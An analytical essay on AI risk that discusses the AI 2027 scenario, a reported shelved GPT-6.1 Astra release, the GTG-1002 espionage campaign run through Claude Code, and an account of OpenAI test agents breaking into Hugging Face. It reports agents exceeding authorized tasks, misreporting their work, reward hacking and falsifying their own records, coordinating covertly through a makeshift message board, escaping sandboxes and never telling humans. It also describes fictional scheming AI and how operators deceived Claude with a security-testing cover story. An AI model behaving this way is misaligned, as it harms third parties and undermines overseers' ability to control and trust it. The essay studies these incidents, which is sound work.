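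The answers to the four questions therefore change halfway through this ending. At first an AI knowingly disobeys and people stop it. Later the AI obeys, and any harm would come from what committee members intend. A split committee and an alert Congress might still stop a seizure of power. The precaution most likely to prevent one would have been giving Congress and the courts control over changes to the Spec before Safer-4 existed.

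Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might stay in control from the same dangerous starting point, not as a recommendation. They call its technical assumptions optimistic. OpenBrain takes about three months to solve an alignment problem that researchers in 2025 did not know how to solve.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 a real company, OpenAI, decided against releasing a model that had misbehaved in its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The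 public account comes largely from Jain's comments to the *Wall Street Journal*, so it is hard to judge how often the model misbehaved or how seriously.

The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or giving up, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted limits. This looks much like the conflict in the scenario, where training for success weakens the model's adherence to its rules. The similarity isn't proof, since OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate, keep the same base model, and reward correct behaviour in training.

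That plan has the same problem OpenBrain had with Agent-3. If the misreporting stops after retraining, OpenAI will need a way to tell an honest model from one that misreports more skilfully.

The evidence on inscrutability is mixed. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway. The tests were simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards off, and the model may have suspected this. But the testers could find this reasoning, which they could not have done if Astra reasoned in neuralese. However, Engadget quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

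None of this shows a model seeking power. A model can exceed a task's limits to finish the task without having any ambitions beyond it. GPT-6.1 Astra is more like Agent-3, which misleads its users and cares too much about looking good, than Agent-4, which has a plan. People could also still intervene. When another OpenAI model got around a network restriction during training on 20 September, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

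OpenAI was more cautious than the committee is in the race ending. Cancelling a release would not have stopped Agent-4, because OpenBrain never sells it and it does its damage inside the company. But Mint reports that OpenAI also halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. OpenAI did this with competitors close behind, while the scenario's executives are too frightened to try it in that position.

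### Where the argument may fail

Grace wrote her objections before the scenario appeared, but they apply to most of its steps. First, she doubts that useful AI systems must pursue goals relentlessly. A household robot could run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and keep the house tidy without ever looking for a new way to make it tidier. A thermostat at the other extreme would fund research and build a mining empire to hold a room at 68 degrees. Many systems could fall between these two, and customers have reason to prefer those nearer the robot, because an AI that pursues its goal by every available means does damage whenever its user describes the goal slightly wrongly. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

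Her picture of an economy that mostly wanted systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal, is now out of date. By 2026 OpenAI was designing agents to handle complex work with little help. Her point about incentives has held up better, since OpenAI had a more persistent agent ready but declined to sell it because the agent overstepped its limits.

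The scenario suggests in reply that customers and companies punish only the damage they notice. Agent-4 is useful and well-behaved for as long as anyone could replace it. It also has a jumble of competing drives rather than one goal it pursues perfectly, and that is enough for it to scheme. Grace would answer that nobody has measured how much goal-seeking is enough. Some pressure towards it surely exists, but experiments are needed to find out how strong that pressure is and how much goal-seeking it takes to cause a disaster.

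Some people expect an AI to grow more single-minded by itself, because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes effort and so has reason to fix them. Grace is not sure it would succeed. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could decide to value oranges and pears equally, and its preferences would still be circular. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this problem by building a successor with one clear aim. It can do so because it is very good at designing minds, so its success is little evidence of what weaker systems would do.

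Her other main objection is that an AI with slightly wrong aims might not be a catastrophe. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by another decent person's values as catastrophic. An AI whose aims fell within that human range might be no worse. AI systems also learn from examples, so they may be less likely to miss something essential than a person trying to list everything they value. Programs trained on photographs, for instance, almost never produce a face without a nose. If an AI learns human values as well as these programs learn faces, the result could be quite good.

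One weakness of the comparison is that every photograph of a face is a correct example, while OpenBrain's honesty training contains lies that fooled the graders, and most of its other training isn't about values at all. Grace acknowledges that if training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended aims, its real aims could be almost anything. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary training produces systems that pretend. Observing more good behaviour can't settle this, because a system that pretends would behave well too, but better tools for reading networks might. Kokotajlo and colleagues are unsure how alien Agent-4 would be, and think it quite plausible that it would care about people to some extent.

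The claim that such an AI would win is the hardest to test. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their account of Agent-5's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A sceptic can't refute the claim just by finding a mistake in the plan, since a cleverer system might have a better one. For the same reason, the particular events of 2028 to 2030 give the claim little support. The earlier part of the scenario, in which people keep handing over authority because each handover is useful, is more persuasive.

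### Dates and arguments

In the scenario, an AI that can do the work of the best programmers arrives in March 2027, one that outdoes every human AI researcher in August, and one that far surpasses people at every mental task in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the first date partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend such trends. Later dates depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is much harder to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

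Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that AI 2027 shows roughly the most likely timing. They never claimed that 2027 was their median date for human-level AI, which was somewhat later and differed from author to author. The median normally falls later than the most likely date when a forecast allows for long delays. Because of this gap, a delay of one year would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

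The argument about aims doesn't depend on any of these dates. A company in 2040 that rewards what its graders can check, and cannot read what its model has learned, would face the same uncertainty as OpenBrain. But speed affects whether people can do anything about it. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day, and OpenBrain has only about ten researchers inside the project with real experience of aligning such advanced systems. Slower progress would allow more time to check the work and train more such researchers, but it would not help much if the company spent the extra years building models whose reasoning nobody could read.

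## An espionage campaign run by an AI agent

Agent-4 is fictional, but real AI agents were already breaking into computer networks in 2025. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, closed the accounts as it found them, and named the group behind them GTG-1002.

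Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic believes this is the first documented large-scale cyberattack that an AI carried out mostly without human intervention.

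### Who did what

The operators built a software framework around Claude and gave it a target. The framework split the attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work on its own.

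Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators lied to it. They said they worked for a legitimate security company that was testing its clients' defences. Such companies try to break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Each small job looked like ordinary work because Claude saw it without the rest of the plan.

People still made the most important decisions. An operator had to approve the step from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take. In its shorter announcement of the campaign, Anthropic estimates that each attack involved perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator then spent only 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. *Mapping AI-enabled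 cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic (2026), adds that an operator also directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

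### Doubts about the account

Outsiders could not check most of this. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that other defenders can search for. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

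The 80 to 90 per cent figure attracted the most suspicion. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a "hybrid model" and thought conventional scripts could have saved as much work. The figure also covers only tactical work, so it appears to leave out building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", although he thought it would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

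The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected the claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Even if these objections are right, it may still have been new for an AI to coordinate so much of an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that it was, though he agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial. His view is consistent with data from Guru and colleagues, who compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but it got the maximum risk score of 100 because its agent linked the techniques into a whole operation.

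The evidence against China is mostly private too. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had yet confirmed it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could use private ones, and suspected they wanted someone to notice.

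GTG-1002 was misuse, whoever the operators were, because they intended the harm and Claude did what they wanted, even though Anthropic forbids it. There is little evidence that Claude knew they intended harm, since they had hidden their purpose, though the whole pattern of jobs might have revealed it. The operators could have stopped whenever their approval was needed, whereas Anthropic could act only once it had found the accounts. The most direct precaution would have been to check whether these customers were security testers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends riskier security work through a verification programme.

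### Attacks with fewer people

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and its agents kept looking for software flaws while the group's members were away.

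In these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The evidence was better than in 2025 because Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded the result, although Anthropic still gave no overall figures for misuse.

In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage of the break-in. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the AI system watched for security updates to common software, worked out what flaw each update repaired, and launched an attack without waiting for approval. Its operators appear to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A year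 earlier, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (Axios, 2025) reported experts' warnings that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Before these attacks, Richard Ngo questioned whether misuse and misalignment should be separate categories in a talk titled *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024). He drew on research he had done at OpenAI and offered the argument as a provocation. A person has to misuse an AI tool step by step, but can misuse an AI agent by telling it to go off and do something harmful. From then on, the agent behaves much like a misaligned one that decided to do the same thing itself. Ngo doubts that how the process began should determine how people classify the danger.

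GTG-1002 only partly fits Ngo's description, because its operators gave further instructions several times in each attack. The system Google found fits it much better. The description has therefore become more accurate as attackers have left more of the work to agents.

His technical argument is that preventing misuse and preventing misalignment take much of the same work. Companies need similar monitoring systems whether they are watching users for misuse or models for misalignment. GTG-1002 was caught because of its sustained activity, which would have looked just as suspicious if Claude had begun the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect long attacks in which an AI chooses its own next move.

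The victims of an attack have even less reason to care who ordered it. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) summarises advice from Italian officials who had seen agents break into many systems within hours. Each action looked like normal traffic, so defenders had to examine the origin, frequency and order of requests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as missing authentication and passwords left in shared code. Fixing these makes break-ins harder whether a spy is directing the agent or it is acting on its own.

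Monitoring for one danger can still miss the other. If Anthropic had searched Claude's reasoning for signs that Claude was deceiving someone, it might have found none, because the operators were the ones lying. Verifying customers' identities would do just as little about a system like Agent-4, which deceives honest employees of the company that built it.

Ngo also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment. Although somebody plants a backdoor and deceptive alignment arises in training, developers facing either one have to find rare inputs that completely change the model's behavior.

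When looking for the cause, however, Lamerton and Roger could find traces of a planted loyalty in the training data, but an aim that grew out of rewarding success would leave no planted examples there. Developers could discover both problems with the same test, but they could respond to a planted loyalty by removing the attacker's data, whereas an aim that grew out of rewarding success could require them to rethink their whole method of training.

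Ngo also compares jailbreaks with steganography, the sending of hidden messages, which people worried about misalignment fear AI systems will use with one another. A jailbreak is an input, usually from a person, that gets a model to break its rules, such as the story about security testing that the operators told Claude. He sees the same underlying problem in both, since one party gives a model an input that makes it do something bad. A model that required evidence of authorisation would be harder for either a person or another AI to fool. But this would not help if the model receiving the message already agreed with the sender, as Agent-4 does when it is supposed to be monitoring Agent-5.

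### When it matters who gave the order

Some defences work only if a person gave the first instruction. Anthropic's immediate response to GTG-1002 was to ban its accounts, which made sense because the danger came from the people using them. If Claude had started the attack unprompted, other copies of the model would probably have had the same tendency. Banning one customer would have left those copies running, so Anthropic would have needed to retrain or withdraw the model. In the actual case, retraining Claude would not have stopped the operators from taking their framework to another company's model.

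Prosecution and deterrence also depend on a person having decided to attack. A hacker may hold back for fear of prison, and a government for fear of retaliation. Neither threat applies when agents attack without being told to, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A court might still punish a developer for carelessness, which would encourage companies to build and test agents more carefully but would not discourage anyone from ordering an attack.

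These measures are weaker than they sound, even against human attackers. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, one political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his activity looked like theirs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that looks for other people's AI services to run on, which hides its operators and protects them from bans. The system Google found ran partly on models its operators hosted themselves, so no company could have cut it off completely by closing accounts.

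The culprit may also be impossible to identify. In late November 2026 Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News reports that nobody knows who was responsible. Google's analysts inferred from comments in the code that the attackers they studied spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state. Courts cannot prosecute unidentified attackers, so those who expect to stay anonymous have little reason to fear punishment.

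Ngo's approach therefore suits the early hours of an attack, when defenders have to shut out the intruder whether or not anyone sent it. Afterwards, they need to know whether a person told the AI to attack, so that they can decide whether to look for a culprit or repair a model.

### States, terrorists and misaligned coalitions

Ngo thinks the kind of actor matters more to governments than whether a person or an AI made the decision. Most discussions of AI and biological weapons concern terrorists, who might use a model that anyone can download, and this is an argument against releasing such models. However, Ngo thinks armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have capable AI whatever companies release, so he suggests that more open models might be the better policy against states, because they would help people defend themselves. How much AI helps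 with making these weapons is a separate question.

He makes a similar point about misalignment. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has given to a million users, and different again from one that runs throughout a major military.

The GTG-1002 case supports him on this. If Saade is right that state hackers could use private models, losing access to Claude would hurt them less than it would hurt a small criminal group. But state hackers and small criminal groups have become harder to tell apart. Anthropic reported in 2026 that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, since one person with agents can do what used to take a skilled team.

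Ngo proposes replacing the old distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and companies that break the law. He argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. He also hopes the idea will keep AI safety from splitting into two camps, one afraid of small groups with powerful AI and the other afraid of governments and large companies.

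Reeves's coup fits this definition well. The generals need an independent off switch for his robots whether the robots are loyal to him or only pretending to be. But it would soon matter who was in charge, because the generals could end the coup by arresting Reeves or making a deal only if he could call off the robots. Capturing him would achieve very little if the AI systems were using him.

GTG-1002 fits less well, because stealing secrets is not obviously a way of seizing power and governments disagree about when spying is illegitimate. Claude was also an unusual member of the coalition, since the operators had to trick it into joining and it might have refused to continue if it had known the full context. Defenders who treat the people and the AI as a single opponent could overlook that telling the AI the truth might stop an attack.

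The definition also leaves out harm in which nobody seizes power. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) had already used such a case to question the usual categories. Grace thought it likely that AI would give some people what they wanted at the expense of distant or future resources that they didn't own or didn't care about. Those people might break no law and want no power over anyone, and their AI systems might do exactly what they asked.

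## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, on computers it believed were cut off from the internet. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

People have explained the break-in as a loss of control, as negligence at OpenAI, and as a task that the agents carried out too literally, and there is some evidence for each. None of these explanations involves misuse, because no person wanted to harm Hugging Face.

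### A test with impossible problems

The test, ExploitGym, is a collection of hacking problems. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally stop the models from attempting dangerous hacking.

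Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But all the sandboxes got their software from the same internal server, where agents could see what other agents had fetched and could leave messages in the names of folders they created.

Some of ExploitGym's problems have no solution, because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. This wasn't intended, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 problems, about 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that came up on the agents' message board, so an unsolved problem was nearly fifty times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

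*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. The three report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

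The agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the software server, and into Hugging Face by combining login credentials left exposed online with flaws in the company's systems. They copied four private code repositories. Customers seem to have lost little. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

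About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when the AI it uses to sort through security alerts connected several suspicious signals. The company locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose AI was responsible.

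To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the log was full of attack code and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off this kind of safeguard for the attackers' test. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on their own machines.

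OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents were by then also attacking. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, eight days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

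### What the agents were after

The agents with impossible problems looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any problem. But they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

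So the agents spent days trying to deceive an examiner that didn't exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones and to falsify the records of their own actions. Then they attacked Hugging Face, hoping that data from other test runs would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer and secondarily a search for answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them.

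OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for answers. The difference somewhat affects how worrying the attack was, because stolen answers help with only one test, while knowledge of how cheating is detected could be used again and again. At least 96 agents falsified small parts of their own records, though only as experiments. They almost always meant to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an agent trying to hide from people.

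These findings about motive are less certain than the counts. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to rely for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

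### The case for calling it a loss of control

The agents knew that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its problem was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

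The agents also organised themselves. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, and then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while that agent was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of solving their problem but might help the rest. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. It treated the other agents as an authority on what it was allowed to do, and did not consult any human.

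No agent told a person what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others thought they had no way to do it, though they never looked for one.

OpenAI had already tried to correct this behaviour. On 5 July it took the software server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. It replaced the server, which erased the earlier messages, and fixed the vulnerability the agents had used. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI explains that some of them had been in training while the earlier board existed and had learned then to look for such channels.

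Whether people lost control of the agents depends on the definition. From 8 to 20 July OpenAI could not reliably direct them, so the case arguably meets the European definition. It doesn't meet the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, the day it understood what had happened. By 23 July it reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but six days later it found one more version still running.

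The agents did not try to keep themselves running, and many agreed to experiments that would end their own run. Most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, though nobody has established what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. These events are reassuring about these agents' aims, but much less so about OpenAI's control over them, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack.

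The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think tighter security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

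### The case for calling it negligence

OpenAI had about two months of warnings. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to get past the network restrictions. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the software server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the notes and replied with their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI saw one using this message board.

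A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm during the test that would lead to the break-in. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings.

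OpenAI can say in its defence that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. It had repaired the earlier flaw and reported it to the server software's developer. It also writes that its incident-response leaders had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. However, another team had seen the message board in May and the responders of 27 June had identified it, but this information didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart.

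Negligence means failing to take precautions that one could and should have taken. OpenAI clearly could have taken some. It already had a system that scans the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI says the version it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In another experiment after the attack, agents that worked with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software were over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they would have hidden what the models could do, but it is less clear why measuring hacking skill required leaving out the instructions to stay within bounds.

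Whether OpenAI should have taken these precautions depends on what its staff could have foreseen. In May that was perhaps debatable. After 5 July they knew that agents in this same test had seized a server. The simplest way to prevent the break-in would have been to keep the test off until someone had worked out how the agents were cooperating.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport sees such harms as side effects of reckless experiments. Schneier on Security asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under US computer intrusion law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that also began as an experiment and spread out of control. Morris released his program onto the internet deliberately, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI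 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### A task taken too literally?

Before METR's findings came out, a milder explanation was popular. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

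OpenAI's models had done something like this in training. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time showing a particular date and hour. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent searched its surroundings until it found a way to take full control of the machine, then changed the time. It had done what OpenAI asked by means that OpenAI would never have approved, and the training process rewarded it.

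But the ExploitGym agents did not follow their instructions literally. The instructions said to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. An agent that followed them literally would have reported that the problem was impossible or run out of time. These agents understood the instructions and spent days working out how to appear to have obeyed them. Their reasoning also shows that they knew Hugging Face was outside the task, though Fortune could not have known this when it published.

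The models single-mindedly pursued the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI found that it had been teaching its models to do this. It asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received full credit. Both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task increased over the training runs that produced the research model.

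The agents had a clear instruction but had learned that scores mattered more, so the problem was more serious than a misunderstanding that could be fixed with a clearer instruction. OpenAI was also responsible, because it had unknowingly rewarded the habit. OpenAI argues that people want a clever agent to take some shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to punish.

The agents made one real mistake, which was to believe that a scorer checked their methods. Without that belief, they might have submitted their flags on 9 July and never touched Hugging Face. But the mistake was about how to cheat, so correcting it would have left OpenAI with agents that cheated successfully and false test results.

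### Other tests that got out of hand

Anthropic had this problem too, and disclosed in 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The word "misconfigured" suggests that the people who set up the tests made mistakes, so negligence is the natural first explanation. At OpenAI, the agents got through an existing barrier, so fixing the settings would not have been enough.

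Britain's AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during hacking tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

Such tests are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will see this behaviour, because developers and testers remove the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that required a combination of impossible problems, great persistence and messages from other agents. Yet a developer must test a model's dangerous abilities before deciding which safeguards it needs. The most capable models will therefore spend some time with the fewest restrictions, and containing them during that time will depend on the sandbox.

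### Krueger's objection to "accident or misuse"

The software developer Simon Willison called the attack accidental in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger had already objected to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argues that it makes a harm sound unpredictable when it was a painfully obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. "Misuse" is also misleading, because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy something and succeeded.

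Krueger thinks most of the danger of human extinction from AI lies between misuse and loss of control. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. Competing developers persuade themselves that they can cut corners, and they leave everyone else to bear much of the risk. He compares this to climate change and expects the same behavior with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders, unless governments regulate it.

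OpenAI's staff knowingly took a risk when they restarted the tests on 7 July, but a much smaller one than gambling with other people's lives. They knew that the agents had taken over one server and might damage another, and the new precautions they added turned out to be too weak. There is no good evidence that competition influenced their decision. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so their findings can't settle whether it did.

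### Why "accident" need not excuse anyone

Several people who replied to Krueger did not think the word "accident" excused anyone. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" did excuse people, because it suggests that the system was at fault and no particular person or company did wrong. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose official commission of inquiry had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame.

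Usage varies, however. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, replied that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

Krueger admitted that Shah had a good point, but worried that people who blame the developer may decide that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. OpenAI's response to the break-in shows why those incentives matter. The company has promised stricter isolation and wider monitoring, and it expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. These measures are sensible and would have helped in June, but they take time, and a company that fears falling behind will be tempted to relax them.

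### Does it still matter what the developer wanted?

Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that does so because they wanted it to. Krueger might find the second case too silly to need a name, but Byrnes had found that newcomers assumed any talk of AI killing everyone was about wicked people using it, even after he had told them many times that he meant something else. Without the distinction, he would lose a way of explaining what worried him.

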